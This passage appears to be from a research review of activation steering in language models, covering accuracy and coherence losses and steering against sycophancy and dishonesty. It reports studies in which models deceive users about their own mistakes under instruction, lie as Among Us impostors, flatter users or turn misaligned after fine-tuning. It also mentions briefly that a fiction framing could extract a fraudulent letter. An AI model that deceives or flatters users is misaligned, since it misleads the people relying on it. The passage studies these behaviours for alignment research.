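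Raj's steering began at the start of the answer, so it had little opportunity to affect a one-letter answer but acted throughout a GSM8K solution. HellaSwag falls in between because the model scores a whole sentence ending. That may be why HellaSwag was often the benchmark that limited steering in Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. In Llama 3.1, MMLU did so more often.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also reports that the number of steered tokens matters. Its experiments steered OLMo 3 7B to change its rate of harmful replies and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Steering only a short stretch at the start of the reply gave most of the behavioral control. Steering the rest of the reply as well added a little more control but lowered accuracy further.

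Other GSM8K results show smaller losses than Raj's. Bhandari and Wade steered three models toward a chosen sentiment, usually to half of the largest effect they could get, and accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points. They haven't yet reported on sycophancy. Compressing one of those models, Mistral 7B, to four bits per weight lowered its accuracy by 18 points without any steering. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports that a method acting on several layers largely preserved GSM8K accuracy under strong steering. MMLU fell by 0.03, which the paper attributes to sampling noise, though a loss of that size would use up Raj's entire middle budget. Plain CAA did much worse in the same paper, where applying it to sycophancy at four layers of Gemma 2 2B pushed perplexity far outside the acceptable range at every nonzero coefficient.

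Accuracy losses don't always grow smoothly with steering strength. When Bhandari and Wade steered the length of a model's reasoning, its replies changed gradually or hardly at all until a threshold, beyond which the model produced empty or endless text. GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 8 points at settings away from the threshold and 53 points at settings near it. A smooth curve fitted to the first group would not predict the losses in the second.

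The coefficients at which this happened differed much more between models than the relative doses did. Mistral was reliable up to a coefficient of 4 and Gemma 2 9B up to 200, but as relative doses those limits are about 0.38 and 0.50. Qwen's limit was lower, at a relative dose of about 0.15.

### Results for sycophancy

In Raj's procedure, the layer chosen for steering sycophancy was 12 in Llama 2, 16 in Llama 3.1, 13 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. Qwen's layer is noticeably later relative to its depth, since Qwen has 28 layers and the other models have 32. The candidate coefficients for reducing sycophancy were −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2.

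The sycophancy questions cover two subjects, politics and research on language processing. To see whether steering carries over between them, Raj built new vectors from each subject separately, kept the layers and coefficients from the 3% budget, and tested the vectors on both subjects. The table shows how many percentage points steering away from sycophancy added to the probability of the non-sycophantic answer.

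| Model | Research vector, on research | Research vector, on politics | Politics vector, on politics | Politics vector, on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7 | −2.6 | −1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.6 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 1.0 |

Six of the eight off-subject gains have confidence intervals above zero. The interval for Mistral's −2.6 is entirely below zero, so a vector meant to reduce sycophancy increased it on political questions. The largest gain, 26.4 points in Llama 3.1, shrank to 7.0 on the other subject, so much of that vector's effect was probably specific to questions about research.

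Raj summarizes this by the share of the original gain that remained on the new subject. The median share was 46.5% across the nine conditions (in both steering directions) where the original gain was clear. Individual ratios ran from about −70% to over 260%, since many divide one small number by another. The table's column averages are 7.3 points on the vector's own subject and 3.6 on the other. These averages are steadier than the ratios and lead to much the same conclusion.

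Sycophancy steering also worked on free text. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts at the frozen 3% settings, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 4 for sycophancy. The average score was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with steering away from sycophancy and 2.77 with steering toward it. The change was larger on research prompts than on political ones. Because the prompts were about opinions, a lower score could mean that the model had become more candid or just that it disagreed more often.

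Subtracting the hallucination vectors raised the probability of the truthful answer on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by 9.2 points in Llama 2, 5.1 in Mistral and 4.2 in Llama 3.1, but did not clearly change it in Qwen. In open-ended replies, the average hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vectors.

Raj discarded 12 of the 288 sets of replies because at least one reply in each had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when steering away from refusal and five when steering toward hallucination. All of these settings had met the 3% budget during selection.

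## Fluency and coherence in open-ended text

A steered model can pass multiple-choice tests and still write badly, as Raj's unfinished Llama 3.1 replies show. In longer text, steering acts on hundreds of tokens in a row, and each bad token becomes part of the context for the tokens after it.

### How text breaks down

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) includes samples of Qwen 2.5 7B's writing at increasing steering strengths. In one series, the model answers a question about how to recycle household items, with both a prompt to be funny and a steering vector for humor. A judge model scored humor and coherence from 0 to 100.

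| α | Humor | Coherence | The reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | A list of materials, with a joke about each |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | Still a list, but with long digressions about Bruce Willis and *The Avengers* |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | Begins with paper and plastic, then trails off into "like, like, like" |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | Fragments joined by "like" and "totally" |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | Little besides "like", "just" and "no" |

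At α = 2.5 the humor score was still 55.9, which on its own would suggest that the model was moderately funny. Other traits stayed more coherent at that coefficient, with scores of 18.8 for a "passionate" persona, which had started writing in capitals, and 37.1 for a defeatist one.

Repetition tends to sustain itself because a language model predicts the next word from the text so far. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) measured this in long stories modeled on Joseph Conrad's sea fiction. A judge model rated 82% of unsteered continuations as clean when the preceding text was clean, but only 28% when that text had fully degenerated. Steering at a constant strength raised the share of degenerate passages from 50% without steering to 65%, and adaptive steering raised it to 58%.

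Coherence can also break down abruptly. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered 16 layers of Qwen 3.5 27B at once. At a coefficient of 3, only 20% of answers scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence, and at 5, 1% did. Some of the failed answers were nearly empty.

### How judges score coherence

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated safety classifiers may mistake broken text, such as repeated words, strings of punctuation or placeholder fragments, for the intended behavior. A separate coherence score guards against this, but what it measures depends on the judge's instructions. Izawa and colleagues told their judge that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100, so a fluent reply that endorses a user's mistake would get full marks.

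They also compared the judge's scores with the choices of three people, who picked the more coherent reply from each of 60 pairs. The people agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time. But each pair contained one reply scoring above 80 and one scoring 10 to 30, so the check doesn't show whether the judge can detect a small loss of coherence.

The pass mark also affects comparisons, because a high one can make a method that hardly steers at all look better than it should. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* required a quality score of 85 and then tried other pass marks. The results of three methods with weak effects barely changed, because their text met even the strict standard.

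Across all trials in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which covered many settings, steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the topic, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted text. These averages suggest that careless steering is very damaging, but a well-chosen setting could do much better.

### Amplifying and suppressing a trait

Most of the examples so far involve adding a trait. Izawa and colleagues tested both adding and subtracting six traits (evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humor, passion and defeatism) on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made each vector from replies to 20 questions under five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other discouraging it. They then steered every token of the reply.

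For all six traits in both models, coherence began to fall at higher steering strengths when a trait was suppressed than when it was amplified, and it fell less steeply. Izawa and colleagues attribute this to how unusual the resulting text is. A chat model rarely writes like a villain or a flatterer, so amplifying such traits makes it produce unfamiliar text. Suppressing them moves it toward its usual neutral style, and the text deteriorates only when the steering is too strong.

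This is encouraging for anyone trying to reduce sycophancy, but subtraction isn't safer in general. In the CAA paper's MMLU check, subtracting the vector did more harm than adding it. The direction that harms prose more is evidently not always the one that harms knowledge more.

Izawa and colleagues also tested whether the usual metrics would have revealed the collapse in coherence. MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. That fits Bhandari and Wade's explanation that a one-letter answer barely exposes the model to steering. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell modestly, and only at strengths above those at which coherence collapsed.

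Perplexity was unreliable as well. Izawa and colleagues measured how poorly the unsteered model predicted the steered text. In Qwen, perplexity worsened by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence fell more under amplification. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely. A probable weakness of this measure is that repetition is easy to predict. After ten repetitions of "like", an eleventh is likely, so very bad text can have low perplexity.

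### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage came from steering the residual stream, which mixes information about the trait with everything else the model has computed, so they looked for a narrower place to intervene. Each transformer layer contains a set of attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, followed by an MLP, a network that processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP all add their output to the residual stream.

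They located the relevant heads in three steps:

1. Compute the trait vector throughout the network and find where its direction changes sharply and then settles. This happened at the attention heads of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama.
2. Score each head in that layer by the dot product of its own contribution to the trait vector with the vector for all the heads combined. A high score means that the head contributes strongly in the shared direction.
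3. Steer the highest-scoring heads and leave the rest alone.

Three of the 28 heads in Qwen's layer and three of the 32 in Llama's scored highly for every trait. Izawa and colleagues call these "style modulation heads". For hallucination in Qwen, they steered three heads in layer 19 instead, because that layer had more effect. When they switched off high-scoring heads in Qwen, prompts asking for a trait became much less effective, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

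To compare steering locations, they measured how well each one controlled a trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above, and averaged over that range. These are the scores for suppressing sycophancy, where higher is better:

| What they steered | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, just after the attention heads | 87.4 | 65.2 |
| Combined output of all heads in the layer | 82.7 | 58.2 |
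| Three style modulation heads | 91.4 | 91.5 |

The improvement was small in Qwen and large in Llama. Across both directions and all six traits, steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The exceptions in Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream after the attention heads worked best.

The sycophancy in this test came from a system prompt that told the model to please the user, so a weaker response to that prompt would count as success. The same heads may not control a model's spontaneous tendency to accept users' mistakes. If they mainly affect style, as their name suggests, steering them might remove the gushing tone but leave the false agreement. The method may also be harder to apply to larger models. Izawa and colleagues found such heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and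 Qwen 3 30B.

### Uniform and selective honesty steering

Another way to limit the damage is to steer only some tokens. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compared uniform steering with two selective methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The steering mainly targeted dishonesty, but also dismissive replies to distressed users.

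The honesty training set has 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole during a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. Each scenario has two versions of the system prompt, which differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Each scenario also specifies what the model must disclose, so omitting that information counts as dishonesty. The test set has another 112 scenarios.

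Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and trained a classifier on these averages to separate honest replies from dishonest ones. The classifier gives a unit vector v̂ that points toward honesty and a boundary m between the two groups. In Llama, v̂ was close to the direction CAA would have produced, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. For a token with activation h, the projection ρ = h · v̂ measures how far h lies along the honesty direction.

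Uniform steering uses the CAA formula and ignores ρ:

h' = h + αv

The two selective methods change a token only if ρ < m, meaning that it falls on the dishonest side. Steer-to-target moves the token to a fixed position s:

h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂

Steer-to-mirror reflects it across the boundary:

h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

An α of 1 reflects the token exactly, and a larger α moves it past its mirror image. In the target method, α sets how many standard deviations s lies beyond the average honest reply.

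Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 3. A token at −0.2 is barely on the dishonest side. The target method moves it by 3 − (−0.2) = 3.2, while a full mirror moves it by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The table adds two more tokens and a uniform push of 3 for comparison.

| Token's position | Uniform | Target | Mirror, α = 1 | Mirror, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| −0.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
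| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the strength Herbster and colleagues used for honesty, α = 4. At that strength, the mirror method still moves borderline tokens only slightly, but it moves clearly dishonest ones further than the target method does. Their setting for the target method, α = 36, was also strong. The standard deviations it counts come from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens, so 36 of them is less extreme than it sounds, but it probably still puts the target well beyond most honest tokens.

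### Choosing a layer and strength

Herbster and colleagues tried steering at all 80 layers of Llama and all 64 of Qwen, at several strengths. A judge model scored honesty and coherence separately. The researchers chose the most honest setting that kept at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence score with an honest prompt. That score was 95, so the cutoff was about 85.5.

The best layers were 26 in Llama and 32 in Qwen. The scores below are for steering every token, including the prompt.

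| Condition | Llama honesty | Llama coherence | Qwen honesty | Qwen coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Deceptive prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Deceptive prompt, uniform | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Deceptive prompt, target | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Deceptive prompt, mirror | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

All three methods made the model much more honest. In Llama, uniform and target steering closed about three quarters of the gap between the deceptive and honest prompts, and the mirror closed 55%. In Qwen, uniform steering closed 78% and the mirror only 37%.

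Steering only the reply was much less effective. Llama's honesty score under uniform steering was 38 instead of 75. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the deceptive instruction before the model starts to answer.

A full sweep of layers takes a lot of computation, and the best layer differs between models. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rank layers by how cleanly the training examples separate along the steering vector, which takes almost no extra computation, and test only the top three. For open-ended replies on five behaviors, including sycophancy, those layers gave a median of 90% to 100% of the best improvement available, depending on the method used to build the vector. This approach needs 15 steered runs per behavior, compared with 110 for their full sweep.

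### What honesty steering did to ordinary tasks

The three methods had nearly the same coherence scores in Llama, but very different effects on performance in ordinary tasks. On AlpacaEval, a judge compared each steered model's answers with the unsteered model's, so a win rate of 0.50 would mean no loss. The win rates come from *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post that accompanies the paper.

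| Llama 3.3 70B, honesty steering | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | about 0.09 | about 69 |
| Target | about 0.09 | 65.8 |
| Mirror | about 0.42 | 78.9 |

Uniform and target steering both passed the 90% coherence rule, yet the judge preferred the unsteered model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The rule did not detect the damage partly because Herbster and colleagues applied it to replies about the model's own mistakes, not to everyday requests. Text can also be fluent and well organized without being a good answer.

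The target method lost 16 points on MMLU, which is surprising because it was designed to leave honest tokens alone. Herbster and colleagues traced the loss to the position of the boundary. They had trained the classifier only on honest and dishonest accounts of mistakes, and in Llama the tokens of ordinary answers fell near or below the boundary. The target method treated those tokens as dishonest and moved them all the way to the target. The mirror moved them much less because they were close to the boundary, like the token at −0.2 in the example.

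In Qwen, ordinary text caused no such problem, and target steering for honesty lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points. A developer would need to check where neutral text falls in each new model before relying on the target method.

The mirror's advantage in Llama comes partly from steering the model less. It had the smallest capability loss but also the smallest gain in honesty, so a fairer test would weaken uniform steering until it matched the mirror's honesty score and then compare win rates. An experiment on toxic replies suggests that the mirror would still have the higher win rate. In that experiment, uniform steering had a win rate of 0.37 at its lowest strength, while the mirror stayed between 0.49 and 0.53 at every strength tested. This isn't conclusive for honesty, since toxicity is a different trait.

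### Longer conversations

Damage that accumulates over a conversation may not be visible in single replies. Herbster and colleagues had a steered model talk to an unsteered copy of itself that played the user. In 20 honesty scenarios, the user asked about a different part of a concealed failure on each of five turns. In 40 compassion scenarios, a distressed user sought support for ten turns.

Repetition was measured by how often a sentence closely resembled one from an earlier turn and how often four-word sequences recurred. Both rates rise in any long conversation, so the steered models were compared with unsteered ones. In Llama, uniform steering caused the most repetition, followed by target steering, while the mirror method stayed close to the unsteered honest model. All three methods kept the model honest and coherent for the full five turns.

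Uniform steering did worse in the longer compassion conversations. Coherence declined over the ten turns, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18%. At strengths higher than the one chosen, uniform steering also lengthened single replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

### Honesty under other kinds of pressure

The training scenarios all involved admitting mistakes, so Herbster and colleagues used MASK to test whether the vector also worked in other situations. Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% without steering to 81.2% with target steering, 77.1% with uniform steering and 75.5% with the mirror. Qwen's rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. Llama's gains were largest when the lie concerned a known fact or one supplied in the prompt.

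MASK doesn't penalize evasion, so a vague or broken answer might also improve the score. This could explain some of the gain from uniform and target steering in Llama, given how much those methods damaged ordinary answers. The explanation is less plausible for the mirror, which achieved most of the same improvement with little loss of ability.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* also improved MASK scores, by spreading steering strength over many layers along a bell-shaped curve. This beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven models. In two models, it also beat other ways of dividing the same total strength across layers.

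Herbster and colleagues then tested whether the vector would still work after the model's weights changed. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the original model's vector raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. The same vector also worked on other fine-tuned models in an auditing benchmark.

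The other misbehavior was more persistent. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and honesty steering reduced it only to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method, even though the steered model was more honest than the original by MASK's standard.

### Honesty in a game of deception

In the game *Among Us*, two impostors try to avoid detection by the rest of the crew. Language models playing as impostors readily lie without being told to, because lying helps them win. Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors toward honesty. In Llama, the impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with target steering and to 20% with the mirror. Steering also helped the crew win more often in Qwen.

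They argue that becoming honest made the impostors lose, since neither method measurably reduced capability. But their own benchmarks show that target steering lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so that model may have lost because it played badly. The mirror is better evidence, because it lowered MMLU by only about 3 points and still reduced impostor wins by more than half. Honesty probably explains most of that drop, but the further fall to 5% could reflect either more honesty or worse play.

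Even if honesty explains the whole result, the model has become worse at something users may legitimately want. Everyone in the game has agreed to be deceived, so an impostor who confesses is playing badly. The same steering might interfere with fiction. For example, a novelist who asks for a murderer's false alibi could get a confession, although Herbster and colleagues didn't test this.

Selective steering doesn't solve the problem, because the tokens of a bluff are likely to fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, where the method is designed to act. A developer could turn steering off for games and stories, but would need a reliable way to recognize them. Otherwise, a user could get the model to write a fraudulent letter by calling it a scene in a novel.

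## Tests of whether steering also suppresses justified agreement

Steering against sycophancy may also remove justified agreement, much as honesty steering can stop a model from bluffing in a game where bluffing is allowed. Most tests compare how often a model agrees with its users before and after steering. That rate falls whether the model has become more discerning or simply disagrees more often regardless of whether the user is right.

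| What the user does | A less sycophantic model | A contrarian model |
|---|---|---|
| States a falsehood | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Challenges a correct answer without giving a reason | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer |
| States a fact | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Offers good evidence against a wrong answer | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer |

The two models behave differently only when the user is right, which sycophancy tests rarely allow.

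### Both sides of 25 topics

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of 25 topics, in separate conversations. Each prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, stated an opinion or claim, and asked whether the model agreed, yes or no. Thirteen topics were matters of opinion, six were common misconceptions, and six were "hard facts" such as the shape of the earth. Buchan ran each of the 50 statements 20 times.

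The test distinguishes three hypotheses:

1. Steering reduces only sycophantic agreement.
2. Steering makes the model disagree more with everything, by the same amount.
3. Steering makes the model disagree more in general, but some kinds of agreement are more vulnerable than others.

Asking about both sides also shows which topics the model was sycophantic on to begin with. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time with the reverse, which apparently reflects a preference for books rather than sycophancy. Buchan called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, with an average agreement rate of 93%.

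The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before a disagreeing reply minus the average before an agreeing one. At a strength of 2, sycophantic agreement fell by 89% and agreement with correct hard facts fell by 14%, from baselines of 93% and 96%. This supports the third hypothesis. The two falls differed by 75 points, compared with 7 for a random direction on a subset of the statements. The result therefore depends on the vector's direction, as it did in Raj's random-vector controls.

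Buchan also reports a 20% fall across all six correct hard facts. The 96% baseline matches the average for only five of them. The unsteered model endorsed the sixth, that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, just 55% of the time, and including it lowers the baseline to 89%. The 14% figure is better for comparing the two kinds of agreement at similar baselines, but the 20% figure is probably a better estimate of the overall damage.

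A sweep of strengths from 0 to 4 gave similar results. Sycophantic agreement was 33% at strength 1 and 9% at strength 2, while agreement with correct facts was 78% and 72%. At strength 4 the output broke down, and fewer than 68% of replies gave a usable answer. If the baseline for facts was 89%, as in the main test, agreement with them fell by about 11 points at strength 1 and 17 at strength 2. If the loss were quadratic, a 17-point drop at strength 2 would imply a drop of only about 4 points at strength 1. The samples are small, but the loss looks closer to linear, which would mean that even weak steering noticeably reduces agreement with correct facts.

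The prompt made a large difference. This table shows agreement before and after steering at a strength of 1, on three sycophantic topics and three hard facts:

| Prompt | Both sides of an opinion | Correct hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 93% → 41% | 100% → 97% |
| Neutral | 5% → 0% | 100% → 70% |
| Expert giving an honest assessment | 2% → 2% | 100% → 93% |

With the neutral prompt, there was almost no sycophancy to remove, and steering mostly removed justified agreement. Each figure for facts comes from about 30 replies, but the fall from 100% to 70% is too large to attribute to chance. This result is the most worrying for practical use because the neutral prompt is closer to how people normally check facts; few ask the assistant to pose as a friend first.

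Buchan tried the same method on Mistral 7B, but sycophantic agreement fell only from 96% to 85%, which was too small a drop to test whether the effect was selective.

### How one vector can push both kinds of agreement

Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied noticeably different regions of Llama's activation space, yet the steering vector pointed about equally into both. This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical space whose three coordinates are the model's inclination to say yes, its deference to the user and its recall of a fact.

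- Agreeing with a cat lover: (1, 1, 0)
- Agreeing that the earth is round: (1, 0, 1)
- Disagreeing: (−1, 0, 0)

The second coordinate distinguishes the two kinds of agreement. But the average agreement is (1, ½, ½), so the vector from agreement to disagreement is (−2, −½, −½), and adding it lowers the inclination to say yes by 2 in both cases. Adding the same vector every time may therefore suppress both kinds of agreement equally, even when they are easy to tell apart from the activations.

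The real regions may partly reflect subject matter, because the sycophantic replies were mostly about things like pets, drinks and seasons, while the factual ones were about science and history.

If steering pushes equally against both kinds of agreement, it is unclear why factual agreement mostly survives. Buchan suggests that the difference may develop as the model writes its reply, or may exist in individual attention heads but get blurred in the residual stream. A simpler possibility is that the model was more confident about the facts before steering. Suppose it agrees with the cat lover with 95% probability (odds of 19 to 1) and that the earth is round with 99.9% probability (odds of 999 to 1). In 20 trials, both would look like near-total agreement. An equal push that divides both odds by 100 would lower the probabilities to 16% and 91%, drops of 79 and 9 percentage points.

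The probabilities of "yes" and "no" would show whether this happened, but Buchan only counted sampled answers. Buchan acknowledges that the paper's measure of sycophancy may actually capture how shallow the agreement is. That measure, the lower of a topic's two agreement rates, predicted the effect of steering with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Some of the correlation is probably built in, since steering can't reduce agreement with a side the model already rejects.

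### More selective vectors

In the invented example, subtracting factual agreement from sycophantic agreement gives (0, 1, −1), so steering with the result doesn't change the inclination to say yes. In 2025, Vennemeyer and colleagues tried to distinguish the two kinds of agreement by building separate vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in layers 2 to 10 (a cosine similarity of 0.99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). Layer 8, which Buchan used, may have been too early to distinguish them, although Buchan's vector was also unselective at layer 16, halfway through Llama.

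Averaged over layers, the sycophantic-agreement vector changed its target behavior by 16.6 points in Qwen3-30B, while the largest change in another behavior averaged 1.0. This is limited evidence that the vector is selective, because the researchers kept only questions that the model could answer. The model therefore began with almost no sycophantic agreement and the maximum possible genuine agreement, so they had to add sycophancy. A vector that encouraged the model to say yes to everything would also have increased sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement at its maximum.

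A harder test based on TruthfulQA is more convincing because the unsteered model often agreed with false claims and rarely with true ones, so both rates of agreement had room to rise. In that test, the vector changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behavior. Praise also seems to be separate, since its direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions for both kinds of agreement.

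In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model make each reply more sycophantic in three successive rewrites, and more rejecting in another three. They kept the sparse-autoencoder features whose average activity never fell from one step to the next. In Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy and rejection formed two separate components, so it may be possible to remove one without adding the other. Their best method sets the sycophancy features to zero instead of pushing the model toward disagreement.

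It scored 0.33 on a measure of sycophancy, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary persona vector and 0.33 for the best prompt. Its advantage over the persona vector is uncertain because the test had only 50 scenarios with widely varying scores, and 0.33 was the best result from ten settings. The measure covers emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, so it doesn't test whether steering also reduced justified agreement.

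In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) wanted to turn sycophancy up or down gradually, partly to avoid over-correction. They split each activation into a part that varies between sycophantic and honest examples and a remainder, then multiplied the first part by β² and the remainder by β, where β = 1 means no change. Raising β reduced sycophancy fairly consistently across three models and three datasets (an average rank correlation of 0.92 with honesty). The average shift was 15.4 points, compared with 8.7 for four other methods.

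The lead over the best of those four methods is much smaller. When the goal was to reduce sycophancy, the new method achieved 15.4 points, compared with 13.4 for examples in the prompt and 13.2 for CAA. The multiple-choice tests counted every agreement with the user's suggestion as sycophantic, so they could not detect the over-correction that the dial was meant to avoid.

### Skeptics, judges and devil's advocates

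Kelkar and colleagues steered models with role vectors, which were not built to target sycophancy. A role vector is the model's average activation while playing a role minus its average activation as the default assistant. They tested the vectors on 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion, and compared the log-probabilities of the agreeing answer and the alternative. On this measure, the skeptic, judge and devil's advocate vectors averaged 68% of CAA's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

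Counting the answers the model prefers gives a different ranking. In Gemma, the roles reduced sycophantic answers by an average of 9.2 points, and CAA reduced them by 8.9. In Qwen, the roles reduced them by 13.0 points and CAA by 20.9, mainly because the judge vector reduced them by only 4.4.

Random vectors also lowered Qwen's log-probability measure. At the strength used for CAA, the average drop was 1.10, more than half of CAA's 1.97, though individual vectors varied widely. At the strength used for the roles, the average drop was 0.76, compared with about 1.9 for the roles. Part of the apparent reduction in Qwen's sycophancy may therefore be a response to any disturbance. Random vectors had little effect on Gemma.

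To check for over-correction, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. Without steering, all 16 replies contained the correct fact, and the same was true with each of the skeptic, judge and CAA vectors. With the devil's advocate vector, 13 replies were correct and the grader couldn't classify the other three.

This is weak evidence that justified agreement survives steering. Only the eight true claims test it, and if steering spoiled 14% of such replies, all eight would still pass about 30% of the time. The grader was an AI model that was not blinded to which vector had produced each reply. It checked only for the correct fact, so a reply that began "I must respectfully disagree" and then confirmed what the user had said would have passed.

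In the abstract on the ICML website, Kelkar and colleagues make the stronger claim that role vectors, unlike CAA, keep the model accurate when the user is right. They dropped this claim from the current version of the paper. The original scoring used a keyword search and gave CAA 9 out of 16, partly because it classed a response correctly agreeing that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging.

Role names also don't reliably predict what a vector will do. The contrarian vector reduced sycophancy in both models, but in Qwen this required steering away from the contrarian role.

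### Accepting corrections

Justified agreement includes changing a wrong answer after a good objection. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong, without giving a reason. In Qwen3-4B, steering cut the share of right answers that the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers that the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. A test that measured only abandoned right answers would have missed the drop in corrections. Overall accuracy did not change.

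Lee then tried steering only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 for steering with perfect knowledge of which answers were right.

In these steering tests, the model had to answer without reasoning first. Without steering, Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its replies were limited to 96 tokens and 43% when the limit was 1,024. With the longer limit, its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points after it was challenged, so even an empty challenge can help if the model has enough tokens to reason. Lee also found that caving and self-correction shared an internal signal in short replies but not in long ones. Steering might therefore be more selective with long replies, but there would also be more self-correction for it to suppress.

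Steering against sycophancy may also weaken a model's response to real evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared how activations shift when a user only insists and when the model receives evidence. The two shifts pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity around 0.6). With the overlap removed, 10 of 36 steering settings improved responses to evidence without making the model cave more, up from 5. This improvement is modest, since four or five settings would pass if steering changed the three scores involved independently and at random.

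Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models defer to users as part of a general tendency to use whatever information is in the prompt. In two open models, prompts and steering that reduced deference to users also reduced acceptance of claims from experts, textbooks and tools, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two reductions. Prompts alone had a similar effect in four frontier models (correlation 0.87), so prompting has this problem too.

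### The missing "capitulation direction"

Steering a model to stand firm assumes that its activations contain a direction for giving in. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They challenged the models' answers to trivia questions in four ways, such as expressing doubt or claiming expertise. They then compared activations just before the second reply between cases where the model gave in and cases where it didn't, using cases from the same question so that differences between topics would not affect the result.

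The researchers scored each direction by the chance that it would rank a case of giving in above a case of holding firm, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the cases used to build it. But the activations had 1,536 dimensions, enough to separate 52 cases under almost any labels. In the full study, the best scores on questions left out of the calculation were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, well below the 0.70 required in advance. The same procedure scored 1.00 at detecting whether the user had pushed back at all, so it can find a strong signal when there is one.

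Aamir and Bin Adil tested only two very small models and one position in the prompt. Larger models may have such a direction, or the signal may lie in particular attention heads. They also didn't try steering, because they had decided to do so only if the direction passed. Their result is most useful as a warning against trusting a direction checked only on its own training examples.

### What a test must include

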